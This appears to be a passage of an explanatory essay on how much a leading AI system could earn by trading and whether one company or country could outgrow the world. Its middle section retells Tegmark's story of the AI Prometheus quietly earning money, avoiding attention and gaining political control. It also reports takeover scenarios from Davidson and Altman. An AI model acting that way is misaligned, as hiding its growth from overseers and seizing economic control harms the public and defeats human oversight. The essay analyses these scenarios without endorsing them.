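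Borrowing also makes a trader vulnerable when others know what it owns. Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund, Situational Awareness, had disclosed 42 positions worth $13.7 billion at the end of March 2026, according to Protos' *Former FTX member Leopold Aschenbrenner's $20B AI fund blows up* (2026). After the fund collapsed in July, he told investors that shares publicly linked to it had come under growing selling pressure. Financial Express' *'Very expensive scars'* reports that he compared the result to a bank run. A leader that changed its positions every day would reveal less in its quarterly filings. But anyone who trades more than $20 million of listed American shares in a day must register with the SEC as a large trader, so regulators could still identify the leader.

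Trading in other markets would raise the total. Traders exchange about $3 trillion of currency a day for immediate delivery. The leader would make another $10 billion there in six months if exchange rates move 0.5% a day, the square-root law also holds for currencies, and it is again right on 70% of days. Foreign shares, bonds and commodities would add more. Derivatives, such as options and futures, would let the leader take large positions with less cash. They wouldn't remove market impact, since the dealers who sell them often hedge by trading the underlying shares.

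Private deals could avoid much of the impact. A leader with enough cash could look for forced sales, like the one in which Citadel bought Situational Awareness's shares, and use its forecasts to choose among them.

A six-month lead might be worth tens of billions of dollars. That would be an extraordinary profit for a new firm, but Jane Street earned a similar amount in seven months of 2026 against strong competitors. Once rivals caught up, the leader would keep its money but lose most of its future income. A general system could use the six months to try to make its lead last.

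### Could one company or country outgrow the rest?

The physicist Max Tegmark opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about a general AI that gives its creators control of the world. The Omega team, a secret group inside a company, builds an AI named Prometheus. At first it does small paid tasks on one of Amazon's websites, but it can't earn more than about $1 million a day there without attracting attention. The team then has it make animated films, and later design products for a network of front companies. The profits pay for news organisations and political influence, which eventually give the team control.

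Prometheus soon reaches the capacity of its first market, as a trading system would, but it keeps growing because it can move into other businesses. The story depends on no rival building a similar AI, nobody in the team revealing the secret, and governments failing to react in time.

Tom Davidson examines the economics of such a takeover in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today a larger economy doesn't automatically grow faster. If AI and robots could do all work, however, a country could turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output. Davidson models this by making each country's growth rate proportional to its output:

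output after t years = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the speed. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 0.001. The first initially grows at 6% a year and the second at 4%. The larger country's share of their combined output rises from 60% to 69% after ten years and 93% after sixteen. The formula gives the larger country infinite output before the end of the seventeenth year, so its growth would have to slow before then.

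The argument that one country could outgrow the rest of the world gets weaker once countries trade. America produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could outgrow it if they traded with one another. A country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest on its own. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution.

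He finds copying a more serious obstacle. Other countries can take apart a robot, steal designs or train their own models on the answers of the leader's AI. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services to foreign manufacturers, such as German factories, which could then make the new machines themselves. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that make American companies rich. A commenter in a forum discussion of the article, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replies that leaks would become rare once AIs had replaced the people who know the secrets. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and others neither attacked it nor cut off its trade.

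Davidson considers it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that a single company could do the same. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of it. If the company started with $1 trillion and its machines could build copies of themselves every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. When he wrote the article, Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year soon after human-level AI arrived, which would give the company only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible, because AI might first improve its own software very rapidly.

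The profits from a trading lead would make little difference to this race, because the outcome depends mostly on how fast machines can reproduce, which has nothing to do with trading. A company that started with the $13 billion from the six-month scenario would need 15 doublings to pass $400 trillion, while one that started with $1 trillion would need nine. If machines doubled every month, the first company would be only six months behind the second. If they doubled every year, it would need 15 years, and rivals would have plenty of time to catch up.

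Altman described a similar outcome to OpenAI's staff in October 2026, according to Inc. Russia, which summarises a report by The Information. In his scenario, one developer's self-improving AI would give the developer enough economic power to cut off everyone else's computing power. He reportedly mentioned this for completeness, alongside two plans for international control.

A trading fortune could matter more if people who are rich when machines replace workers stay rich. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that they will unless governments tax capital heavily. At present, when wealthy people buy more machines, they need more workers to operate them, which raises wages and lowers the return on capital. If robots need no workers, almost all income will go to the robots' owners, and the gap between those who save the most and everyone else will keep growing. Trammell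 and Patel also expect the rich to earn higher returns because many of the best investments are in private companies.

They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. For American incomes before redistribution, it is 0.42. They suggest that after full automation it might settle around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. A temporary trading edge would then be much more valuable, because the system's creator could invest the profits in robots and AI companies and keep a large share of the world's income even after rivals had copied the system.

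Critics doubt several steps of this argument. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complains that it is easy to lose track of the argument's separate parts, such as how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who actually pays a tax. Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* reports that the technology analyst Ben Thompson expects people to find new kinds of valuable work, as they did when farming needed fewer of them. He also thinks it is contradictory to assume that AI will dominate everything while today's property laws survive. If those laws fail, a trader's fortune may disappear too.
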